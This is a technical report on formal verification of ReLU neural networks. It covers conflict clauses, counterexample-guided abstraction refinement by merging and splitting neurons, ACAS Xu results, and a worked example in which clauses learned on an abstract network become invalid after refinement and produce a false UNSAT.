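# Abstraction refinement for verifying ReLU neural networks, and when learned conflict clauses stop being valid

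## ReLU networks, case splitting, conflict clauses and the CEGAR loop

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field that proves facts about computer systems. Unlike a test, which runs a network on some inputs, a verifier considers every input in a region at once, and either proves that the network's output stays within a stated limit or produces an input for which it does not. Such proofs require a lot of computation, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network. In abstraction refinement, one response to this problem, the verifier first checks a smaller network built from the original, and restores detail only when the smaller network violates the limit on an input for which the original does not.

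Verifiers can also save effort by recording combinations of internal states that they have already shown to be impossible. These records are called conflict clauses. They can't be combined freely with abstraction refinement, because each refinement restores detail and so produces a different network, for which an earlier clause may be false.

### The network and the query

A ReLU network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the preceding layer, usually adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. These two states are the neuron's phases. The output neuron normally applies no ReLU. Verification is difficult only because the phases are unknown. Once they are all known, the network is a linear function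 of its input, and linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can settle any question about its largest output.

A verification query consists of a network N, a box of inputs (a lower and an upper limit for each input number), and an output condition y > c, where y is the network's single output and c is a fixed threshold. The answer is SAT if some input in the box makes y exceed c, and UNSAT if none does. The condition describes a bad outcome, so UNSAT is the desired answer. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022) use this form in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* and note that other queries reduce to it.

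In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified a family of 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. One of their queries was whether a network could ever advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. The answer was UNSAT for all 42 networks they tested with this query.

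The problem is NP-complete, so a SAT answer can be checked quickly with the right evidence, but every known algorithm takes exponential time on the hardest instances. Katz and colleagues published a proof of this, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and closed gaps in it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The original proof used a violating input as the evidence without showing that there is always one with few enough digits to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange use the phases of the neurons instead, since a linear program can then check whether any violating input produces those phases. Their proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU neurons, because the problem can be solved in polynomial time when that number is bounded. The problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, one output and inputs confined to a box.

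### Case splitting as a search tree

A verifier can replace a single ReLU constraint by a choice between two linear cases:

y = ReLU(x) holds exactly when (x ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (x ≥ 0 and y = x).

Both cases include x = 0 and agree there, so that point can be assigned to either phase. In a case split, the verifier picks a neuron, assumes one phase, examines what follows, and then does the same for the other phase. Repeated splits form a tree. The root is the original query, each branch point corresponds to a neuron, and the two edges below it correspond to that neuron's phases. The trail is the list of phases fixed on the path from the root to a given node. Each phase is written as a literal, where r1 means that neuron v1 is active and ¬r1 means that it is inactive.

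At each node, the verifier computes bounds on the neurons' outputs under the current trail. If these bounds exclude y > c, the trail is infeasible and the verifier abandons everything below it. If the verifier finds an actual violating input, it returns SAT. If every branch is infeasible, it returns UNSAT.

With n neurons the tree may have 2^n leaves, or 2^300 for an ACAS Xu network. In practice far fewer splits are needed, mostly because the computed limits often determine a neuron's phase. For example, a neuron whose weighted sum cannot fall below 1 is active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons settled the phases of all the others. The trees were still large, and proving one property on 41 of the networks took 1,522,384 splits in total.

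### How an infeasible trail becomes a clause

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −2 and 2, and three hidden neurons. Neuron v1 receives x1, neuron v2 receives x2, and neuron v3 receives −x1 − x2. The output y is the unweighted sum of the three neurons' outputs. The query is whether y > 3 is possible. The phases of v1 and v2 determine the following.

| Phases | Output y | Largest y | y > 3 possible? |
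|---|---|---|---|
| r1, r2 | x1 + x2 | 4 | yes |
| r1, ¬r2 | the larger of x1 and −x2 | 2 | no |
| ¬r1, r2 | the larger of x2 and −x1 | 2 | no |
| ¬r1, ¬r2 | −x1 − x2 | 4 | yes |

A verifier does not have this table, so it must search. Suppose it splits on v1, assuming v1 is active, and then on v2, assuming v2 is inactive. The trail is now r1, ¬r2, and v3 is undecided. If v3 is active, then y = x1 + (−x1 − x2) = −x2, which is at most 2. If v3 is inactive, then y = x1, which is at most 2. Neither case reaches 3, so the trail is infeasible.

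The verifier can record that no violating input has v1 active and v2 inactive. Equivalently, every violating input has v1 inactive or v2 active, which gives the conflict clause (¬r1 ∨ r2). The verifier builds the clause for a trail of any length in the same way, by negating each literal and joining the results with "or".

The verifier applies the clause by unit propagation: when all literals but one are false under the current trail, the remaining literal must be true, and the verifier can fix that phase without a split. Suppose that in a later run of the same query the verifier begins with v2 and assumes it inactive. Then r2 is false, so ¬r1 must be true and v1 must be inactive. The verifier therefore skips the branch with v1 active and the split on v3 beneath it. In a network this small, it could quickly work out the phases again. In a large one, the same pair of neurons appears below many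 different combinations of earlier splits within a single run, and each time the clause saves the verifier from searching a subtree that may have taken long to refute.

Short clauses are more useful than long ones because they apply in more branches. Negating a whole trail of forty literals gives a clause of forty literals, which is nearly useless because another branch would have to repeat thirty-nine of the trail's literals before the clause implied anything. Verifiers therefore try to find out which splits caused the contradiction. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) does this by inspecting the proof of infeasibility, which is a weighted sum of the network's equations that cannot hold within the known bounds. In the paper's small worked example, the sum must equal 0, but the bounds on its terms keep it at −1 or below. Only one of the bounds used came from a split, the assumption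 that v1 is active. The clause is therefore just ¬r1, the negation of that assumption, and would omit any other split on the trail.

*DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the savings with one query about a handwritten-digit network with two layers of 256 neurons. The verifier Marabou visited 179 nodes and refuted 90 paths, while the clause-learning version, which calls Marabou for the numerical work, visited 17 nodes and refuted 5 paths. Liu, Yang and colleagues chose this query to explain the speed-up, and the wider results are more mixed. Across the digit networks, their tool solved four more UNSAT queries than Marabou but six fewer SAT ones. This is roughly what one should expect, because learned clauses shorten the work of refuting every branch, whereas a SAT query needs only one branch that contains a solution. Isac and colleagues remark that most current verifiers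 lack an architecture in which learned clauses circulate in this way.

### What it means for a clause to be valid

A clause is valid for a query if every violating input of that query satisfies it. If the query is UNSAT, it has no violating inputs, so every clause is valid. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, prove that a verifier can safely use a set of clauses to prune branches and propagate phases if each clause is valid for the query. This condition concerns only one query on one network.

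The three-neuron network shows what happens without it. Raise the threshold and ask whether y > 4 is possible. The largest output is exactly 4, so the answer is UNSAT, and all four combinations in the table are now infeasible. A verifier might finish this run with four clauses:

(¬r1 ∨ ¬r2), (¬r1 ∨ r2), (r1 ∨ ¬r2), (r1 ∨ r2).

No choice of phases satisfies all four clauses, so the query is UNSAT. If we lower the threshold to 3 again and keep the clauses, the verifier finds them contradictory at the outset and answers UNSAT without evaluating any neurons. But the input (2, 2) produces an output of 4, so the verifier has certified a false property, even though it reasoned correctly from clauses that were all true when it learned them.

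Changing the network can also make a clause invalid, even if the query stays the same. Suppose we keep the box and the condition y > 3 but double the weight from v1 to the output. On the input (2, −1), v1 outputs 2 and both v2 and v3 output 0, so y is now 4. This is a violation with v1 active and v2 inactive, the combination that (¬r1 ∨ r2) excludes. The clause is therefore no longer valid for the new network, although the neurons have the same names and weighted sums as before.

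Invalid clauses make only UNSAT answers unreliable. A SAT answer comes with an input that anyone can run through the network to check whether the output exceeds c. An UNSAT answer comes with no input to check, so if an invalid clause has removed the only branch that contained a violation, the result looks the same as a valid proof.

### Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

The loop that creates new networks during verification comes from model checking, which verifies hardware designs and programs by exploring the states they can reach. The obstacle there is the number of states. In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) started from a coarse model, derived automatically from the program's control structures, and used the model's mistakes to decide where to add detail. This method is usually abbreviated as CEGAR. The conference version,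 *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), includes experiments on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches and 10,000 lines of description.

Carried over to neural networks, the loop runs as follows.

1. Abstract: from the original network N, build a smaller network N' whose output is at least that of N on every input. Merging neurons is one way to do so.
2. Check: run the verifier on N' with the same box and the same threshold. If the answer is UNSAT, stop: where N' never exceeds c, N cannot exceed it either.
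3. Test: if the answer is SAT, take the input that the verifier found and run it through N. If N exceeds c as well, the violation is real and the original query is SAT.
4. Refine: if N does not exceed c, the counterexample is spurious, a product of the coarseness of N'. Restore some of the lost detail to obtain a larger network N'', which still lies above N, and return to the check.

The first step makes N' an over-approximation of N. Because a violation has the form y > c, an output that is too high can cause a false alarm but cannot hide a violation. In the running example of Elboher and colleagues, c = 14 and the verifier finds the input (0, 1), on which N' outputs 16. N outputs 9 on that input, so the counterexample is spurious and N' is refined.

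The loop usually terminates because there is a finite amount of detail to restore. At worst, the refinements lead back to N itself, and a counterexample found on N cannot be spurious. However, Elboher and colleagues acknowledge that if the merges are badly chosen, the sequence of small queries can take longer than a single query on N.

Some of that work is repeated, because the plain form of the loop treats each refined network as a new problem and discards every clause from the round before. Discarding the clauses is safe, since each verdict then rests on the current network alone. But N' and N'' may differ by a single neuron, and the verifier then spends much of the new round refuting combinations of phases that it already refuted in the previous one, on a somewhat larger network.

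Clauses learned on N' may be invalid on N'', even though N'' never outputs more than N'. Any input that violates the property on N'' also violates it on N', so its phases in N' satisfy every clause that is valid for N'. But the same input may put a neuron of N'' into a different phase, and the abstract neuron that a clause mentions may no longer exist in N''.

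## Merging and splitting neurons: the scheme of Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz

To run this loop on a neural network, a verifier needs a way to remove neurons without ever lowering the network's output, and a way to bring them back. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019; published at the Computer Aided Verification conference in 2020) provides both. Its abstraction step merges two neurons into one, and its refinement step splits a merged neuron in two. A merged network is still an ordinary ReLU network, so the underlying verifier needs no changes. But merging two arbitrary neurons may lower the output on some inputs, so the scheme first rewrites the network into a form in which increasing any hidden neuron's value moves the output in a known direction.

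### Copying neurons so that each pushes the output one way

In an ordinary network, raising a hidden neuron's value may raise the output along one path and lower it along another, in which case neither a higher nor a lower value is a safe approximation. The preprocessing removes this conflict by replacing each hidden neuron with several copies and dividing its outgoing edges among them.

Each copy carries two labels. It is pos if its outgoing weights are positive and neg if they are negative (a zero weight is equivalent to no edge, so it fits either label). It is inc if raising its value raises the network's output, and dec if lowering its value raises the output. The paper formally defines inc using a strict increase, but this doesn't always hold in a ReLU network, because changing the neuron's value has no effect if every ReLU further along is inactive. The weaker condition that raising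 the value does not lower the output is enough for the argument.

The procedure labels neurons backwards from the output neuron y, which is inc because its value is the output. After labelling a layer, it replaces each neuron v in the preceding layer with up to four copies.

| Copy of v | Outgoing edges that it keeps |
|---|---|
| pos, inc | positive weights to inc neurons |
| pos, dec | positive weights to dec neurons |
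| neg, dec | negative weights to inc neurons |
| neg, inc | negative weights to dec neurons |

The inc and dec labels follow from the edges. For example, if a neg copy feeds inc neurons, raising its value lowers their values and therefore the output, so the copy is dec.

The copying does not change the function that the network computes. Every copy keeps all of v's incoming edges, so it has the same value as v. Each outgoing edge of v keeps its weight on exactly one copy and has weight zero on the others, so every neuron in the next layer receives the same sum as before. For example, a neuron with outgoing weights of 2 to an inc neuron, 4 to a dec neuron and −1 to another inc neuron becomes three copies with one nonzero outgoing edge each. If its value is 3, the three targets receive 6, 12 and −3 both before and after the copying. In the worst case, the number of hidden neurons quadruples.

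These weights come from an example in *Abstraction and Refinement* by Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), who drop the pos and neg labels and need only two copies. They keep the edges with weights 4 and −1 together on one dec copy. One copy is enough because the target's label already determines the sign of a dec neuron's edge, which is negative if the target is inc and positive if it is dec. The hidden layers therefore at most double in size.

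### The merge rule

The scheme can merge two neurons v1 and v2 into an abstract neuron v if they are in the same hidden layer and have the same labels.

- Incoming edges: for each neuron u in the preceding layer, the weight from u to v is the larger of the weights from u to v1 and from u to v2 if the neurons are inc, and the smaller of the two if they are dec.
- Outgoing edges: for each neuron q in the next layer, the weight from v to q is the sum of the weights from v1 to q and from v2 to q.

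Elboher and colleagues assume for simplicity that all biases (the added constants) are zero. When biases are nonzero, Liu, Xing and colleagues give the abstract neuron the larger bias if it is inc and the smaller if it is dec.

The abstract neuron keeps its members' labels, so the scheme can merge it again. Merging until no two neurons in a layer share both labels, which the paper calls abstraction to saturation, leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, however wide the layer was.

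In the paper's example, two values x1 and x2 feed three neurons, all pos and inc, with outgoing weights 5, 3 and 4. The output is as follows, where R is ReLU.

| Network | Output y |
|---|---|
| Original | 5R(x1 − 2x2) + 3R(4x1 − x2) + 4R(2x1 − 3x2) |
| v1 and v2 merged | 8R(4x1 − x2) + 4R(2x1 − 3x2) |
| All three merged | 12R(4x1 − x2) |

In the first merge, the weight from x1 is max(1, 4) = 4, the weight from x2 is max(−2, −1) = −1, and the outgoing weight is 5 + 3 = 8. In the second merge, v3's incoming weights of 2 and −3 are smaller than 4 and −1, so the incoming weights stay the same. The outgoing weight becomes 8 + 4 = 12.

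### Why the output can only rise

Suppose x1 and x2 are not negative. The merged sum, 4x1 − x2, equals v2's sum. It exceeds v1's sum, x1 − 2x2, by 3x1 + x2, and v3's sum, 2x1 − 3x2, by 2x1 + 2x2. Neither difference is negative, and ReLU is nondecreasing, so R(4x1 − x2) is at least as large as each of the three original terms. Replacing v1's term with R(4x1 − x2) and keeping its weight of 5 therefore cannot lower y, and this gives the second row of the table. Doing the same for v3, with its weight of 4, gives the third.

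In general, taking the larger weight on every edge makes an abstract inc neuron's value at least that of each member, provided that the values arriving on those edges are not negative. An inc neuron has non-negative weights to inc targets and non-positive weights to dec targets, so the inc targets can only rise and the dec targets can only fall. Neither change can lower the output. For dec neurons, taking the smaller weights makes the abstract neuron's value at most that of each member, and the signs of the outgoing weights are reversed, so the output again cannot fall.

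Without the condition on the arriving values, the merged network's output can be smaller than the original's. At x1 = x2 = −1, the three weighted sums are 1, −3 and 1, and the original output is 5 + 0 + 4 = 9. The fully merged neuron computes 4(−1) − (−1) = −3, so its output is 0. A verifier that relied on the merged network here could miss a violation. From the second hidden layer onwards, the condition always holds because the arriving values are ReLU outputs, as the caption to the paper's example explains. In the first hidden layer, the arriving values are the network's own inputs, which may be negative. The paper's lemma nevertheless states that the merged network's output is at least the original's for every input. The paper omits the proof for lack of space.

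A change of variables can fix the first layer. The box gives a lower limit for each input, so we can write each input as its lower limit plus a non-negative remainder and move the constants into the biases. If both inputs above range from −1 to 1, the three neurons get biases of 1, −3 and 1, and the merged neuron takes the largest, 1. At x1 = x2 = −1 both remainders are zero, so the merged network outputs 12 × 1 = 12, which is above 9.

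### Choosing what to merge

The increase in output depends on how different the merged neurons were. Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, give an example with one input x between 20 and 21 and two neurons with values 10x and x, which feed the output y with weights 3 and 4. In the original network, y never exceeds 714. After the merge, both weights multiply 10x, so y is 70x, which is at least 1,400. If the query is whether y > 800 is possible, every input in the range is a spurious counterexample. The only available split restores the original network, so it would have been quicker to verify that network directly.

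To limit such losses, Elboher and colleagues propose an alternative to saturation called indicator-guided abstraction. It begins with a set of sample inputs from the box. At each step it merges the two neurons with the most similar incoming weights, measured by the largest difference on any one edge. It stops when the merged network violates the property on one of the samples. In the three-neuron example, the largest difference is 3 for v1 and v2, 2 for v2 and v3, and 1 for v1 and v3, so the method merges v1 and v3 first.

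### Splitting a neuron

The implementation stores which original neurons each abstract neuron represents. A refinement step splits one of these groups in two and recomputes the affected weights from the original network.

The method uses the spurious counterexample to choose which group to split, a choice that matters a good deal for speed. For each incoming edge of an original neuron v currently merged into an abstract neuron, it multiplies the difference between the edge's original and abstract weights by the difference between v's value in the original network and the abstract neuron's value on the counterexample. The score of v is the largest such product, and the neuron with the highest score is removed from its group.

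Suppose the verifier has merged all three neurons of the example and the counterexample is x1 = 1, x2 = 0. The abstract neuron then has the value 4. Neuron v1 has the value 1, and its weight from x1 is 1 while the abstract neuron's is 4, so its score is 3 × 3 = 9. Neuron v2 has the same weights and value as the abstract neuron, so its score is 0. Neuron v3 has the value 2, and its weight on each edge differs from the abstract neuron's by 2, so its score is 2 × 2 = 4. The method therefore splits off v1, which has the highest score, and leaves v2 and v3 merged.

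The paper gives only the scores, but we can compute the output that each split would produce on this input. The original network outputs 25, and the fully merged network outputs 48.

| Neuron split off | Score | Output at (1, 0) after the split |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | 9 | 33 |
| v2 | 0 | 30 |
| v3 | 4 | 40 |

The best neuron to split off is v2, which has the lowest score. It is the reason the merged neuron's weights are so high, and without it the group of v1 and v3 falls back to weights of 2 and −2. The score doesn't account for this change in the rest of the group because it only compares each neuron with the current abstract neuron. It also leaves out the outgoing weights. With a threshold of 31, splitting off v2 would eliminate the counterexample in one step, but the recommended split would not. The indicator-guided method first builds the same grouping that splitting off v2 produces,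 so the paper's two heuristics disagree on this example. A poor choice slows verification but doesn't make the answer wrong, and Elboher and colleagues acknowledge that removing one counterexample may take several splits.

The scheme merges neurons only at the start, and each later step adds one group, so the loop terminates as long as the verifier answers every query. At worst, it ends with the preprocessed network, which computes the same function as N but has up to four times as many hidden neurons.

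### What a split changes in the network

When an abstract neuron v splits into v1 and v2, the variables r1 and r2, one for each new neuron, replace its phase variable r. Either new neuron may still stand for several original ones. Their phases need not match the old phase. At x1 = x2 = 1, the fully merged neuron of the example has the value 3 and is active. Of its members, v2 is active, while v1 and v3 have weighted sums of −1 and are inactive. If an inc neuron is inactive, however, all its members must be inactive too, because its weighted sum is at least that of every member. If a dec neuron is active, so are all its members.

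After a split, neurons in earlier layers and the other neurons in the same layer keep their values. Neurons in later layers are affected even if their names and weights stay the same, because their inputs change. Suppose y in the example were an ordinary hidden neuron with a bias of −40. On the input (1, 0), its weighted sum would be 48 − 40 = 8 before v1 splits off and 33 − 40 = −7 afterwards, so it would switch from active to inactive. A clause may therefore need checking after a split even if it does not mention the split neuron.

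### Why the order matters across adjacent layers

Elboher and colleagues write that only the final grouping determines the weights, not the order in which the scheme merges the members of a group. This is correct within one layer, since neither a maximum nor a sum depends on the order of its terms. However, their formula for the incoming weights applies to a source neuron that the scheme has not yet merged. If the scheme merges neurons in two adjacent layers, it both adds the weights between them and takes their maximum. The largest of several sums is generally not the sum of the largest terms, so the result can depend on which layer the scheme merges first.

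The following calculation is not in the paper. Let u1 and u2 be neurons in one layer and v1 and v2 neurons in the next, all of them pos and inc, with these weights between them:

u1→v1 = 1, u1→v2 = 3, u2→v1 = 4, u2→v2 = 0.

Merging the same two groups in a different order can produce a different network. If we merge the u's first, we add their outgoing weights, which gives 1 + 4 = 5 to v1 and 3 + 0 = 3 to v2. Merging the v's then keeps max(5, 3) = 5. If we merge the v's first, u1 gets the weight max(1, 3) = 3 and u2 gets max(4, 0) = 4, and merging the u's then gives 3 + 4 = 7.

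To see the effect on a refinement step, suppose the network has one input x between 0 and 1, with u1 = u2 = R(x) and y = v1 + v2. Merging the u's and then the v's gives N'.

| Network | Sums received at x = 1 | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| N | v1: 5, v2: 3 | 8 |
| N', both pairs merged | v: 5 | 10 |
| N' after splitting the v's | v1: 5, v2: 3 | 8 |
| N' after splitting the u's | v: 3 + 4 = 7 | 14 |

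With a threshold of 9, the property holds for N, but N' has a spurious counterexample at x = 1. Undoing the most recent merge, which combined the v's, lowers the output to 8 and verifies the property. Splitting the u's while the v's stay merged raises the output to 14, so the refined network is a worse approximation of N than N' was. The scoring rule allows this step because it considers the neurons of every layer.

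This contradicts half of the paper's Lemma 3, which states that N' ≥ N'' ≥ N for every refined network N''. The inequality N'' ≥ N still holds, because the network in the last row is N with only the v's merged. An UNSAT answer for that network is therefore still a valid proof. The termination argument also holds, because it only counts groups. But N' ≥ N'' fails. The paper derives it from the claim that a single merge turns N'' back into N', but merging the u's again here gives a weight of 7, whereas N' had 5.

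A verifier can restore the inequality in two simple ways. It can undo its merges strictly in reverse order, and Elboher and colleagues assume a refinement step of this kind in their later theorem on reusing clauses. Or it can always compute the weights as if it had merged the layers nearest the output first. The weight between the two groups above is then 7 from the start, and N' outputs 14. Splitting the u's leaves the output at 14, and splitting the v's lowers it to 8. Under this convention no split can raise the output, but the initial network is coarser than it needs to be.

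Other ways of splitting may fail more seriously. In NARv, a tool by Liu and colleagues, unrestricted refinement steps do not necessarily produce an over-approximation of N, and the tool uses a dependency graph to determine which steps it may take. With the four weights above, such a failure might happen if a verifier tried to keep the total of 5 by giving the restored u1 and u2 their weights to v1, which are 1 and 4. If u1 = 1 and u2 = 0 is possible, the merged v would then receive 1 and the output would be 2, although N outputs 1 + 3 = 4. An UNSAT answer for the abstract network would therefore prove nothing about N.

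### The ACAS Xu experiments

Elboher and colleagues tested the scheme on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with Marabou answering the queries. ACAS Xu uses sensor readings of the two aircraft's relative position, speeds and directions to select one of 45 networks, then passes the readings to that network. Each network has 310 neurons, with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50, and five outputs. The outputs score five horizontal turning advisories (strong left, weak left, strong right, weak right and clear of conflict), and ACAS Xu selects the one with the lowest score.

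The merge rule assumes a single output and a condition of the form y > c, so a query about several scores needs extra neurons. For instance, to ask whether y2 exceeds y1 or y3, one adds t1 = R(y2 − y1) and t2 = R(y2 − y3) and takes z = t1 + t2 as the new output. Then z > 0 exactly when y2 exceeds at least one of y1 and y3. Preprocessing raises the number of hidden neurons from 300 to 1,200, and abstraction to saturation reduces it to at most 24.

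The first experiment compared the two ways of building the initial network, with a limit of 20 hours per run. Saturation was almost always faster than the more careful indicator-guided method, although Elboher and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that Marabou can easily solve queries on the very coarse networks, even if these networks may need more rounds of refinement. Among the saturation runs that finished, the network on which the verifier settled the query had 268.8 neurons on average, 13% fewer than the original 310. This average excludes runs that timed out, so it may understate how large the networks grew. Growing from 24 hidden neurons to that size takes more than 200 splits, though the verifier need not run after each one.

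They then compared the abstraction-enhanced tool, starting from saturation, with plain Marabou.

| | 90 queries: two properties on each of the 45 networks | 900 robustness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with abstraction | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by plain Marabou | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with abstraction | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Median time of plain Marabou | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Average final size with abstraction | 385 neurons | 104.4 neurons |

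The medians cover only queries that both tools solved. On the first set, abstraction reduced the median time from nearly 18 hours to about 17 minutes and solved 23 more queries. Yet the final networks were larger on average than the originals, which was possible only because preprocessing had increased the number of neurons. Elboher and colleagues presume that these networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. This suggests that neuron count alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify.

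The robustness queries tested whether changing an input by at most 0.1 in each coordinate could make the second-best advisory overtake the best one. For each network, the experimenters chose 20 inputs on which the best advisory led by a wide margin, so most of these queries should have been easy. Abstraction was much faster on most of them, and the final networks were 66% smaller than the originals. But it failed to solve 95 queries within 20 hours, while plain Marabou failed to solve 7. A very coarse network is enough when the margin is large. If the coarse network is not precise enough, the tool has to work through a series of finer ones, whereas plain Marabou starts with the exact network.

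Later papers have used the 2020 tool as a baseline. In their work on residual reasoning, Elboher and colleagues reported that it timed out on 116 of 900 robustness queries for ACAS Xu, with a limit of two hours. Cohen and colleagues, who used the same limit and 20 robustness properties from the 2020 paper, recorded 501 timeouts and 397 finished queries. Because these counts differ so much for nominally the same tool, speed-ups measured against it in different papers are hard to compare, including the factor of 11.6 to 26.6 that Liu, Xing and colleagues report for NARv.

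## A worked example: three learned clauses before and after a split

This section uses a network small enough that a reader can check by hand whether a clause learned before a split still holds after it. The example is original to this report. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and a violation is an output y above 0.4.

### The network and its one merge

In the table below, R stands for ReLU. The abstract network N' results from merging v1 and v2 into a single neuron v.

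| Layer | Original network N | Abstract network N' |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | v1 = R(x1 − 2x2), v2 = R(−2x1 + x2) | v = R(x1 + x2) |
| First hidden layer | z = R(x1 + x2 − 1.5) | the same |
| Second hidden layer | w = R(v1 + v2 − 0.5) | w = R(2v − 0.5) |
| Second hidden layer | t = R(z) | the same |
| Output | y = 0.1w + t | the same |

Edges connect only adjacent layers, so the neuron t is there just to pass z's value on to the output. All the weights after the first hidden layer are positive, so every hidden neuron is already pos and inc, and preprocessing has nothing to copy. For each input, the merge keeps the larger weight, which is 1 for x1 (from v1) and 1 for x2 (from v2). It adds the outgoing weights to get 2. Since the inputs are never negative, the output of N' is at least as large as that of N everywhere in the box.

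More merges are possible, but one is enough here. With only one merge, splitting v restores the original network, so N'' = N in this example.

Two inputs matter for what follows.

| Input | w in N' | y in N' | w in N | y in N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.85) | 2.9 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 3.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first input violates the property on N' but not on N, so it is a spurious counterexample. The second is a real violation, so the correct answer to the original query is SAT. If the verifier returns (1, 1) when it checks N', the loop ends with the right answer. If it returns (0.85, 0.85) instead, it must split v and check N''.

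### Three clauses that are valid on N'

Before it reaches (0.85, 0.85), the verifier can establish three single-literal clauses about N', written rz, rw and rv for the neurons z, w and v.

- **z must be active.** If z is inactive, then x1 + x2 is at most 1.5 and t is 0. So v is at most 1.5, w is at most 2.5, and y is at most 0.25.
- **w must be active.** If w is inactive, then 2v is at most 0.5. Since v is never below x1 + x2, that sum is at most 0.25, which makes z inactive as well, and y is 0.
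- **v must be active.** If v is inactive, then x1 + x2 is at most 0. The only such input in the box is (0, 0), where y is 0.

A real verifier would not need to split on v to learn the third fact, because the bounds already show that x1 + x2 cannot be negative. The example still applies, because a phase that the verifier derives from bounds can be invalid for another network in the same way as one it learns from a failed branch.

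All three clauses are correct. In N', the violating inputs are exactly those with x1 + x2 above 1.625, because y equals 1.2(x1 + x2) − 1.55 wherever z is active. On each of these inputs, z, w and v are active.

### What happens to them on N''

Without any old clauses, a verifier could solve the query on N'' by splitting on v1 and then on v2. If v1 is active, x1 is at least 2x2, so x2 is at most 0.5 and x1 + x2 is at most 1.5. Then z is inactive and v2 is zero, so w is at most 0.5 and y is at most 0.05. The case with v2 active is symmetric. If both are inactive, w is also inactive, and y is the amount by which x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5.

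| Branch of N'' | Largest y | y > 0.4 possible? |
|---|---|---|
| v1 active | 0.05 | no |
| v1 inactive, v2 active | 0.05 | no |
| v1 and v2 inactive | 0.5, at (1, 1) | yes |

Every violation of N'' lies in the last branch, on the inputs with x1 + x2 above 1.9.

The clause rz stays valid, because the output is at most 0.05 when z is inactive. It also lets the verifier avoid splitting. If the verifier fixes z as active at the root, x1 + x2 must be at least 1.5. Neither input can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.5. Then neither x1 − 2x2 nor x2 − 2x1 can be positive, so v1 and v2 are inactive, and so is w. With every phase fixed, a linear program returns (1, 1).

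The neuron w keeps its name in N'', so a verifier might reuse the clause rw unchanged. It would then fix w as active at the root, which requires v1 + v2 to be at least 0.5. At least one of v1 and v2 must then be active, so only the first two branches of the table remain. The verifier refutes both and returns UNSAT, although (1, 1) violates the property.

The clause rv needs a translation because N'' has no neuron v. A natural choice is to replace "v is active" with "v1 or v2 is active", that is, (r1 ∨ r2). The verifier again splits on v1 and refutes the active case. In the inactive case, unit propagation forces v2 to be active, and the verifier refutes that too, so the answer is again UNSAT. Changing the order of the steps doesn't help. If the verifier fixed both neurons as inactive before consulting the clause, the trail would contradict the clause and the verifier would abandon the branch.

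Neither rw nor (r1 ∨ r2) is valid for the query on N'', so Elsaleh and colleagues' proof that pruning with clauses is safe does not apply. Either clause alone is enough to produce the wrong verdict, and the loop then stops and reports that the original network satisfies the property.

A developer could easily miss this error in testing. If the threshold were 0.55 instead of 0.4, with nothing else changed, all three clauses would still be valid on N', and the verifier would still have to refine because the largest output of N' is 0.85. But N never exceeds 0.5, so UNSAT would now be the right answer, and both bad clauses would lead to it, perhaps faster than a sound search would. A benchmark can therefore expose this kind of mistake only if the property is violated and the bad clause removes every branch that contains a violation.

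### Why the two clauses fail

The weighted sums on the input (1, 1) show where N' and N'' part ways.

| Neuron | Weighted sum in N' | Weighted sum in N'' |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0.5, active | 0.5, active |
| w | 3.5, active | −0.5, inactive |
| v, or v1 and v2 | 2, active | −1 and −1, both inactive |

The neuron w fails because its inputs have changed. It is R(2v − 0.5) in N' and R(v1 + v2 − 0.5) in N''. On the input (1, 1), w is inactive in N'' but active in N'. In N', w is inactive only when x1 + x2 is at most 0.25, which is far from any violation.

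Elsaleh and colleagues prove that clauses carry over when the network stays fixed and the new query is at least as strict as the old one. If an input violated the property in the new query and followed the infeasible trail, it would also have done so in the old query, which is a contradiction. This proof needs two conditions that a split removes. Both queries must use the same network, and each literal must refer to the same ReLU constraint in both, which a shared name does not guarantee.

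Undoing the last merge can turn w from active to inactive on a given input, as it does here, but never from inactive to active. This is because undoing the merge never raises the later inc neurons or lowers the later dec neurons, whether v is inc or dec. Elboher and colleagues use this property to prove their pruning theorem for residual reasoning.

The merge itself causes the third failure. Taking the larger weight on each edge combines v1's weight from x1 with v2's weight from x2, which gives a sum that neither neuron computes. Neuron v1 is active only where x1 exceeds 2x2, and v2 only where x2 exceeds 2x1. Both are inactive in the wedge between these regions, which covers half of the box and contains all the real violations. The merged neuron v, however, is active everywhere except at (0, 0).

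This would not happen if one of the merged neurons had the largest weight on every edge. In the previous section's example with weights 5, 3 and 4, v2 had the largest weight on every incoming edge, so the fully merged neuron always had v2's phase. A verifier could check this by comparing the weights, then safely translate "the merged neuron is active" into "v2 is active". But when each neuron has dozens of incoming edges, a single neuron probably won't often have the largest weight on all of them.

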